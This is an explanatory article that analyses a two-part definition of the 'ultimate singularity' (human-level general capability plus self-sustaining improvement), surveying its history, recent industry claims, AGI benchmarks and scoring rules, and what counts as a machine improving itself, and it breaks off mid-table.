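# The "ultimate singularity": a machine intelligence that can do anything humans can and sustain its own improvement

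## The two-part definition and where its ideas come from

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence changes technology and society beyond ordinary forecasting. People have written about it for decades without agreeing on what would have to happen for it to arrive. The "ultimate singularity" is one way of pinning the idea down. It has two conditions, and both must hold:

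1. The machine can do anything humans can do. This is the general-capability condition.
2. The machine can keep its own improvement going. This is the self-sustaining-improvement condition.

The definition excludes a machine that matches people at everything but never improves itself, and a program that gets better at chess forever but can do nothing else.

The term "ultimate singularity" has no known author and no settled use in the research literature, so the only reason to adopt it would be that it is useful. The ideas behind it are familiar, though. The Axios article *The singularity is here, again* (2023) gave a similar definition, describing the singularity as the point at which AI becomes "self-improving and more powerful than humankind". That definition also has two parts, although "more powerful than humankind" is a higher bar than matching what people can do.

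### Some vocabulary

Most of the AI now in dispute consists of models, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous collection of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers. It gives the program examples to predict or tasks to attempt, scores the results, and shifts the numbers slightly so that later attempts score better. Developers need computing power, or compute, to train a model, run it, and try out ideas for the next one. After training, the numbers stay fixed in ordinary use. When a company releases a better model, it has usually done more training, so the thing that improves tends to be a successor, which complicates the idea that "a machine improves itself".

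An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and left to run in a loop. It takes a step, reads the outcome and selects the next step until the job is complete. Developers compare models and agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is good evidence of how well a system does those tasks, but people disagree about how much evidence it gives of wider ability. That disagreement becomes pressing when someone claims that a machine can do "anything".

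Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Writers differ over which human they use for comparison. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined three levels in *The Singularity*: AI is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, his version of superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used AGI for general intelligence at the human level "or beyond", so his term also covers general superintelligence.

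Self-improvement is a different sort of thing from any of these. A trade-press essay, *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026), describes AGI and superintelligence as levels measured against human ability, and recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI helps produce a more capable successor that then does the same. The two-part definition combines a level with a process. In principle, one could check the level at a single point in time with a long enough list of tasks, but nobody could check that way whether the improvement will continue, because that depends on what happens next.

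### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form we know. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of the two men brought up the word. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later quoted part of the sentence as von Neumann's own words in The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), a book chapter. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention thinking machines, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) remarked in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect.

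The thinking machines come from another line of thought. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had started to think. By 1959 the statistician I. J. Good was describing a mechanism. In Good (1962), the first step is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could probably then build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it is itself constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an explosive development in science at that stage, though people would still be doing a good deal of the work.

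Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the widely quoted definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that such a machine would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion", which would make it "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers ends his quotation there, but Vinge includes the rest of the sentence, in which Good adds the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he wanted it built. The paper's abstract opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building one early.

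Good's definition is the nearest ancestor of the general-capability condition, but the two-part definition differs from it in three ways. It requires a machine only to match people, not to far surpass them. Its phrase "anything humans can do" is not, on its face, limited to intellectual activities, as Good's definition is. Most importantly, it lists self-improvement as a separate requirement, whereas Good treats it as a consequence of ultraintelligence. Listing it separately is a sensible precaution if one is unsure that it follows.

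Vinge applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his first published piece on the subject was a short opinion article in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The entry *Singularity* in an online dictionary of science fiction quotes the opening, where he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was partly describing a problem for his own profession, because a novelist who believed this could no longer write a realistic story about an interstellar future.

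Ten years later, in the essay that spread the idea, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only some of those would produce a machine that meets the general-capability condition. Vinge described the essence of the Singularity as "superhumanity" in one place and as the "intellectual runaway" in another, apparently without noticing the difference, which is close to the split between the two conditions. He also sketched a future without the runaway, in which hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off because nobody manages to automate the design work needed for further improvement. He thought people would probably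 remember that time as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed its emphasis. The Kurzweil Library's chapter defines the Singularity as a future period, rather than a single moment, during which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the tendency of each technology to help build the next one faster. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, kept the date of around 2045 and described the event as a merger in which people extend their brains with computing power. In a question-and-answer piece, however, Kurzweil said that the merger is only the precursor, and that the mark of the Singularity is machine intelligence redesigning itself too quickly for unenhanced humans to follow. The merger complicates any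 definition that compares machines with people, because what humans can do would change as they upgraded themselves.

### Four meanings of one word

By the 2000s, people were using the word "singularity" for several different theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted them into schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in that field.

He called Kurzweil's school accelerating change. Its basic claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong form holds that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when future inventions will arrive.

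Yudkowsky called Vinge's school the event horizon. It holds that people cannot foresee the future once something smarter than them shapes it. In its strong form, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being that smart. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. The example doesn't fully support the strong claim, since a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict who will win.

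I. J. Good and Yudkowsky both belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of this view, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

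Yudkowsky observed that the basic claims support one another while the strong ones conflict. Suppose someone makes a prediction for 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller transistors and cheaper computing, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong explosion claim, under which progress would outpace the old trend. Yudkowsky also complained that most definitions of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions. They name a moment but give no argument that anything follows from it. The complaint applies to the two-part definition too. It sets the conditions for a machine to qualify, but whether such a machine would be dangerous, or even especially important, requires a separate argument.

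The remaining meaning is the mathematical one. In mathematics a singularity can be a point where a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero, and some authors take the borrowing literally. Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change of some observable quantity in finite time, and keeps it apart from an intelligence explosion, which only has to carry intelligence rapidly and far beyond the human level. A toy argument that both he and Chalmers repeat shows how infinity could get in. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and

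2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

After four years there have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers and Hutter both say that physical limits would stop the process well before then. Kurzweil also rejects the literal reading. His growth rates are extreme but finite, and he uses "singularity" as a metaphor. Chalmers calls the infinite sense "very strict" and groups acceleration and unpredictability under a "loose" sense. The sense he considers core is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it involves infinities.

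The economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, reduced the choice to two. A weak singularity occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. A strong singularity occurs when machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time; in symbols, if A(t) is the level of AI at time t, then A(t) → ∞ as t approaches some finite date n. (Vinge's "weak" and "strong" superhumanity are unrelated. His weak version is a human-like mind running faster, and his strong version is a mind of a different quality.)

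Kendiukhov uses an example to show that the weak singularity can arrive without the strong one. He assumes that AI improves at the pace of processor performance, doubling every 18 months, and that people start out a hundred times ahead. Machines pass people after about 10 years, which brings the weak singularity. AI then takes over the engineering, and the strong singularity follows about 2 years later. But if the growth rate depends only logarithmically on the engineer's intelligence, the weak singularity still arrives after about 10 years and the strong one never does.

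He prefers the strong definition because it settles disputes about thresholds. If A goes to infinity, it passes every level anyone might name, so any other singularity has happened too. But this holds only for singularities defined as levels of A. He uses processor performance as a stand-in for A, and unlimited processor performance would not by itself give a machine that can do everything a person can, because a single number cannot capture the range of a machine's abilities.

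Of all these senses, the two-part definition is closest to the intelligence explosion, since both involve machines that sustain their own improvement. It is weaker in that a machine exactly level with people and improving at a steady, modest rate would satisfy it, without speeding up or yet being superintelligent. But it also requires general capability, which an intelligence explosion may not need at the start. Kendiukhov points out that runaway growth might begin before AI reaches the human level, if AI became good at developing AI while remaining less generally intelligent than people. Such a system would fail the general-capability condition however fast it improved. Compared with Kendiukhov's own pair of terms, the general-capability condition is roughly the weak singularity with "exceeds" lowered to "matches". The weak singularity doesn't include the self-sustaining-improvement condition,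 and neither condition involves infinity.

### The word in 2026

These differences mattered less when the singularity was expected in the 2040s. In 2026 the people running the largest AI companies were applying the word to the present. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. But on another podcast, released on December 6, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Elon Musk had been saying since January that it was already here. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said we were "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the phrase "the AI exponential".

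All of them had much the same technology in view, so they probably used the term in different senses rather than disagreeing about any measurement, and Altman's sense may have changed between podcasts. Axios quoted Musk's reason: "AI is already superhuman at many things." That is a claim about the level of ability, and "many things" is less than "anything humans can do". Altman's December remarks were about the process of improvement. Sanders quotes him on what might go wrong if "we push the button on full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and on the need to limit how fast and how far it goes. He was plainly speaking of something that had not happened yet, so by his own account the self-sustaining-improvement condition did not hold in December, and presumably it had not held in July either. His July statement could still be true in the accelerating-change sense, which requires only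 very fast change.

Press definitions also varied. Sanders described the singularity as AI advancing so rapidly that it escapes human control and comprehension, and noted that it has no agreed measurable threshold. Axios's 2023 definition required AI to be both self-improving and more powerful than humankind. By August 2026, Axios was defining the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, which drops the comparison with people and requires only that the acceleration has begun. The same August article reported that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, and that people still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. That human involvement doesn't rule out a singularity under the August definition, but it may well under the two-part definition, depending on how much of the work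 the machine must do for the improvement to count as its own.

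## What "anything humans can do" means

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it the start of the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

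The general-capability condition has the same gap. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. "Anything humans can do" leaves these unspecified too, along with whether it covers things a person can't do today but could learn. Until these are specified, two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

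### Which humans, and which tasks

Ordinary English favours a demanding reading of "anything humans can do". "Humans can run a mile in under four minutes" is true, although hardly anyone can do it, so the phrase naturally covers whatever at least one person can do. The machine would then have to match the best person in each field. "Humans can fly to the Moon" is also true, but only of a very large group, which suggests that the machine should match what people can achieve together. Most people who discuss AGI only have in mind what a typical adult can do.

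"Anything" also seems to include making a bed. Many writers nevertheless restrict the comparison to cognitive tasks, meaning those done by thinking, reading, writing and talking. Three choices of human and two choices of task give six readings of the condition:

| Compared with | Cognitive tasks only | Cognitive and physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | The machine can do any mental task that a typical adult can do, such as planning a holiday or following a film. | It can also cook a meal, clean an unfamiliar kitchen and drive home. |
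| The best person in each field | It can match the strongest mathematician at mathematics, the best translator at translation, and so on. | It can also match the best surgeon, carpenter and gymnast. |
| Humanity working together | It can work out anything that an organised group of people could, such as a new branch of science. | It can also build and run what such groups build and run, such as a power grid. |

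The readings get harder to meet further down or to the right. A machine that meets the bottom-right reading meets all six, because a group of people can always give a job to its best member.

No human meets the standard in the middle row, which requires matching the best person in every field. A machine that met it would be far more capable than anyone who has ever lived, so this reading comes close to requiring superintelligence. Under the standard in the top row, a machine could qualify without being better than an ordinary office worker at anything.

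The bottom row raises the question of what counts as "the machine". A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and it seems fair to compare a group of copies with a group of people. But the AGI Society warns that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. A reasonable rule is to count a collection as one machine if the collection itself assigns each job to the right member. If people have to assign the jobs, they are supplying some of the ability.

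When we say what people can do, we often include what they could learn to do. A typical adult can't repair a boiler or speak Finnish this afternoon but could probably learn either. If learning counts, the top row grows to include most ordinary trades, and the machine must either have those skills already or learn them about as quickly as a person would. Even a machine that started with every existing human skill would need to learn, because it would meet new software, new colleagues and jobs that didn't exist when it was built. If it couldn't, it would gradually stop meeting the definition, even if it kept all its original skills.

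### The standard, and why "can" needs a limit

People do things with varying quality, reliability, speed and price, and reliability alone can change whether a machine counts as able to do a task. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, GPT-6 Astra can work unaided for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%. So whether Astra can do a half-day job depends on the success rate required. A 50% rate might be enough for a mathematical proof, because a checker can throw out the failures, but it obviously isn't enough for landing an aeroplane. The sensible standard is the reliability of the people who now do the job, which differs from job to job.

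The condition also has to limit time and money because otherwise any laptop might meet the cognitive version of it. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that one general-purpose machine can run any program, given enough memory and time. If some program, known or unknown, does everything people do with their minds, then any computer with unlimited memory and time could do the same once someone loaded that program.

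Requiring the machine to come with its software already installed doesn't fully solve this. A very simple program could list every possible text in order of length and stop at the first one that a proof checker accepts as a proof of a given theorem. With unlimited time, it would prove anything provable, including everything that human mathematicians have proved. But if the shortest proof is 1,000 characters long and the keyboard has 100 symbols, the program may have to go through about 100^1000 = 10^2000 texts, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nobody would say that this program can do mathematics, and the only reason is the amount of computation it needs.

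The human side needs a limit as well. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation by hand, so "anything humans can do" would include everything computable. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) therefore attaches a budget to every claim that a system is general, with separate limits on computing power, memory, the number of attempts or examples, elapsed time, and the use of outside tools. A natural choice is a budget near the human scale. If a job takes a person a week, the machine shouldn't need a century, and somebody should be able to pay for the machine's work.

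The software around a model can greatly affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7%, for $26,000, in a standard program that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, for $19,000, in a program that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, argues that the lower score is closer to measuring the model alone, and the higher score is closer to measuring a whole optimised system.

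In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the components. They admit the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They add that the human comparison group should at least have the same tools. Testing the whole system seems right for a condition about what a machine can do, rather than how clever it is, since people also use tools such as notebooks.

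### Where the published definitions fall

The best-known attempt to grade human-level ability is Levels of AGI, a framework that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed in *Position* (2023). It rates performance and generality separately. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the performance levels: an Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th, a Virtuoso one the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. A program can rate high on performance and low on generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as the framework's example of a narrow Virtuoso.

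"General" in this scheme means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, according to the table of levels in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required. Levels in the framework also depend on what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it, which suits a condition about what a machine can do. Even the Competent level is harder to reach than it sounds, because systems are compared with skilled adults. If that means adults skilled at the task in question, a Competent general system translates as well as an average translator and drafts contracts as well as an average lawyer, and very few people could do both.

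*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It explicitly rejects a comparison with the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. It excludes motor skills and touch because it aims to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. The paper has a separate economic term, Replacement AI, for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people, making human labour economically obsolete.

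Surveys of AI researchers use two more definitions, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour. Aguilera Briones reports that the first exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a 2023 survey, the median forecasts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). The two milestones sound similar, but Sarma and colleagues interpret the later one as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which may explain some of the 69-year gap. They also note that the framing of a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Forecasts have moved much earlier since the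 survey.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. 吴 splits this into breadth of work, better-than-human performance and high autonomy, and notes that consciousness and emotion play no part in it. The weak point is the word "most", because a machine with no physical abilities could qualify if desk work makes up more than half of the value of all work. Whether it does depends on whether one counts hours, wages or occupations. Unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children, presumably doesn't count. Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic yardsticks in general, pointing out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent.

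*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes one of the more demanding definitions, by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, which says AGI arrives when an AI can "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". This is stricter than even the middle row of the six readings, which requires the machine only to match humans.

| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Standard |
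|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, as defined by Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Cognitive | As good or better; speed counts, cost doesn't |
| Replacement AI | Human workers | Almost all, physical ones included | More effective and more affordable |
| Competent AGI, in Levels of AGI | The median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | As good or better |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Every task | Better and cheaper, without help |
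| Full automation of labour | Human workers | All labour | As above, plus deployment on the RAND reading |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Humans in general | Most economically valuable work | Better, and highly autonomous |
| AGI, for Suleyman and Bhaskar | The smartest humans | All cognitive skills | Better |

Unlike three of the seven definitions, which cover only "most" or "almost all" tasks, "anything humans can do" allows no exceptions. It is closest in breadth to high-level machine intelligence, which also covers every task. But its standard of quality is lower, because the machine only has to match people, and it doesn't mention cost.

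The same evidence can lead to different answers depending on which of these definitions is used. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under five families of definition, the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family that measures task performance. It failed under three others, which are based on levels of capability, psychological testing and how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under the economic family, the claim could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so these results are one person's judgement.

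### A ten-part test

Hendrycks and colleagues went further than most by turning their definition of AGI into a test. They based it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. The theory comes from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores tend to rise and fall together. The AGI test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and adapts the kinds of questions psychologists give people. A score of 100% is supposed to mean AGI.

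They published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each part is worth ten points:

| Part | What the tests involve | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
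| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding hidden rules, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from earlier experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, producing and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
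| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each part's marks are divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), one for planning and one for adaptation. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the one for adaptation. A card-sorting task can test adaptation by making the player infer an unstated rule after being told only whether each move was right. In memory retrieval, both models got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for accuracy. One sample question asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign.

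Of the thirty points between the two models, ten come from sight and hearing, which the GPT-4 that the authors graded lacked, seven from reasoning, and six from mathematics. The score for memory storage didn't change. People can easily answer the sample questions for it, such as what the person they met yesterday was called or what is on their grocery list. The authors say a model that can't answer them has "amnesia", because it has to relearn its context in every interaction.

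Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how developers work around such weaknesses, using what they call "capability contortions". A developer can paste weeks of documents into the text that a model reads before answering, using working memory in place of long-term memory. A developer can also connect the model to a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. They say these workarounds create a "brittle illusion of general capability". Pasting in so much text takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

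The 57% score is out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several stronger models had come out since. The test consists of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders can arrive at different totals.

It is somewhat unclear what a score of 100% would mean. The authors concede that it describes a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything on the list, not just somebody with a college degree. Many graduates would struggle with the sample question about the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts, among which they cite this one, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own proposal also has ten parts, but different ones, including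 attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beats on each part. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost anyone in it. Burnell and colleagues would want further checks even then, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

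### Adding up the parts, or taking the lowest

Suppose that a system gets full marks on nine of the ten parts in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and zero on long-term memory storage. By addition its score is

9 × 10 + 0 = 90%.

Suppose instead that the overall score is the lowest score on any part. The system has full marks on nine parts and none on the tenth, so it scores 0%. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the same system appears close to the goal or nowhere near it.

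"A Definition of AGI" raises this case and says the 90% would mislead, since the system's amnesia would severely limit it. It compares a mind to an engine whose overall power is held back by its weakest components, and recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total. It still reports the sum, which is the better measure of progress. Under the weakest-part rule, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, so the score doesn't show two years of large improvements. Completely repairing GPT-5's memory storage and changing nothing else would raise the sum from 57% to 67%, but it would raise the weakest-part score from 0% to 30%, because speed would then be the weakest part.

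A machine's weakest ability determines whether it meets the general-capability condition, because a single failure disproves the claim that it can do "anything" humans can, however good its average performance is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* similarly says that, of the ten faculties it lists, lagging behind humans in even one clearly means a system can't match the generality of human intelligence. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh applies this reasoning to Astra, saying he would eat his hat if people failed to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

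Under this rule, a blind person would get nothing for visual processing and so score zero overall. That would be absurd if the rule defined intelligence, but the condition is that a machine can do everything humans can. A blind person is plainly intelligent but can't do everything humans can, and the same may be true of a machine.

### The objection that "human-level" means nothing

Majumdar argues that no choice of test will help, because "human-level intelligence" fails to pick out a coherent property in the first place. The argument runs as follows:

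1. People differ widely in ability, culture, education and access to tools.
2. There is no canonical set of tasks on which to compare them, no agreed way to combine their abilities into one level, and no fixed budget of resources.
3. So the statement that a machine performs "at the level of a human" has no definite reference point.
4. Even if someone fixed a reference point, human competence is adapted to a narrow range of environments. People fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and they succeed at other things only because their surroundings have prepared them.
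5. So matching humans would not amount to general problem-solving ability in any formal sense.
6. "Human-level" is therefore a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition.

The first three steps are right that the bare phrase leaves out necessary details, but those details can be supplied. For example, the claim that a given machine performs "at least as well as the median of a thousand adults with secondary schooling, on these five hundred tasks, with the same tools and a day for each" is either true or false. Majumdar's own definition, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), includes these details. A is the system, T the set of tasks, μ the weight that each task gets, Π the measure of performance and B the budget. Majumdar holds that claims about AGI are undefined until someone specifies these details, and specifying them solves the problem.

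Step 4 is true but doesn't undermine the general-capability condition, which requires only the human range of abilities, however narrow that is. The same point answers a related argument in the paper, that "can perform any task" is either impossible or empty. If the tasks include everything, some of them are provably beyond any computer, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If they don't, the claim's meaning depends entirely on which tasks are included. "Anything humans can do" explicitly limits them to tasks humans can do. People can't solve the stopping problem for every program either, so the machine doesn't have to.

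Majumdar has a more technical worry, which is that a small change in the mix of tasks can turn a general system into one that isn't. The definition requires a system to succeed on all but a tolerated share δ of tasks. Suppose it actually fails on a share f, and someone replaces a share η of the mix with a task it always fails. Its failure rate becomes

(1 − η)f + η,

and it loses its status once this exceeds δ. With a tolerance of 5% and an actual failure rate of 1%, η has to be just over 4%. The paper's abstract speaks of "arbitrarily small" changes, but its proof uses a shift larger than δ. A truly tiny change is enough only for a system that was already at the limit. The worry is more serious for the literal reading of "anything", which tolerates no failures at all, so that a single human task the machine can't do is enough to disqualify it. In practice anyone applying the condition will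 have to allow a few exceptions and say how many.

The paper also concludes, from classical results about what computers can't decide, that no computable procedure can correctly determine for every system whether it is AGI. This limits how sure anyone can be from examining a program, but it doesn't change what the claim means. Similarly, it is meaningful to call a medical student competent even though examiners can't test the student on every possible patient.

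The repair still doesn't specify which population or task list to use, so a company could choose a list that its own model passes. Aguilera Briones stresses that whoever sets the definition also decides when they can say "we have arrived", which affects company valuations and regulation.

### Three hard cases

The first case is a system that does all desk work superbly but has no hands. It meets the cognitive readings, as far as its work covers them, and none of the physical ones. It might satisfy OpenAI's charter, which requires only "most" work, but it is neither Replacement AI nor high-level machine intelligence. Hiring people to do the lifting wouldn't change this, because the system still wouldn't be doing the physical work itself. Connecting it to a capable robot body would help show what it lacks. If it can then make breakfast, it lacked equipment. If it can't handle the food properly,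 part of the gap was in its control of movement, and the line between cognitive and physical tasks is less clean than the six readings suggest. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists motor control among its cognitive abilities, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, counts making a sandwich among the tasks today's models still can't do.

Suppose a system matches every expert but costs a thousand times as much, so a day's worth of expert work costs $1 million instead of $1,000. It meets any definition based only on quality, but it isn't Replacement AI or high-level machine intelligence, which both have to be cheaper than people. It seems wrong to say that it "can't" do the work, because a government with an urgent problem might well pay. But if we say only that it can, readers could miss that it would replace almost nobody. The cost can also change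 while the machine's abilities stay the same. If the price of running it halved every year, it would reach the experts' price in about ten years. It seems best to let "can" cover anything somebody could realistically afford to have done once, and to report the price separately. This still rules out the program that searches through 10^2000 texts.

The last system works very well all day but by the next morning has lost everything it learned. It is hard to classify because the answer depends on the length of the task. It matches people on anything that fits into a day, but in a job where a newcomer is slow in the first week and good by the third month, it never improves beyond what it can learn in a day. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* separates learning, which is acquiring knowledge, from memory, which is keeping it, and this system has only learning. Astra showed a mild version of the problem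 on ARC-AGI-3. It invented a shorthand for keeping track of unfamiliar games, which helped it use fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but 虎嗅网 reports that it discarded the notation after use and couldn't build on it from one task to the next.

The obvious remedy is to let the system keep notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would class that as a contortion, a workaround that hides the missing ability. Burnell and colleagues count built-in tools as part of the system and judge it by what it accomplishes, not how. Their approach is better for a condition about what a machine can do, but it requires a long test, because somebody has to give the system and a human newcomer the same job, let both keep notes, and compare them after three months.

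## What counts as a machine improving itself

Suppose a company runs a coding agent built on a model called M1. While the company prepares to train the next model, M2, the agent finds that the script for filtering the training data is discarding good material, and fixes the script. Engineers check the fix and train M2, which turns out better than it would have without the fix. M1 did some of the work and people did the rest, but M1 itself is no better than before. Whether a machine has improved itself here depends on what belongs to the machine and which changes count as improving it.

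### Where the machine ends

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls the line between a system and everything outside it the system boundary. Moving the boundary can change whether a machine counts as improving itself. For example, the program around a model often writes the prompts that the model reads. A useful prompt from that program is outside help if the system is only the model, but it is part of the system's own work if the system includes the program.

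People draw the boundary in at least four ways. The table applies each to the repaired script and to another event, in which the agent writes itself a better tool for searching code.

| What counts as the machine | The agent writes itself a better search tool | The agent fixes the script, and M2 is better |
|---|---|---|
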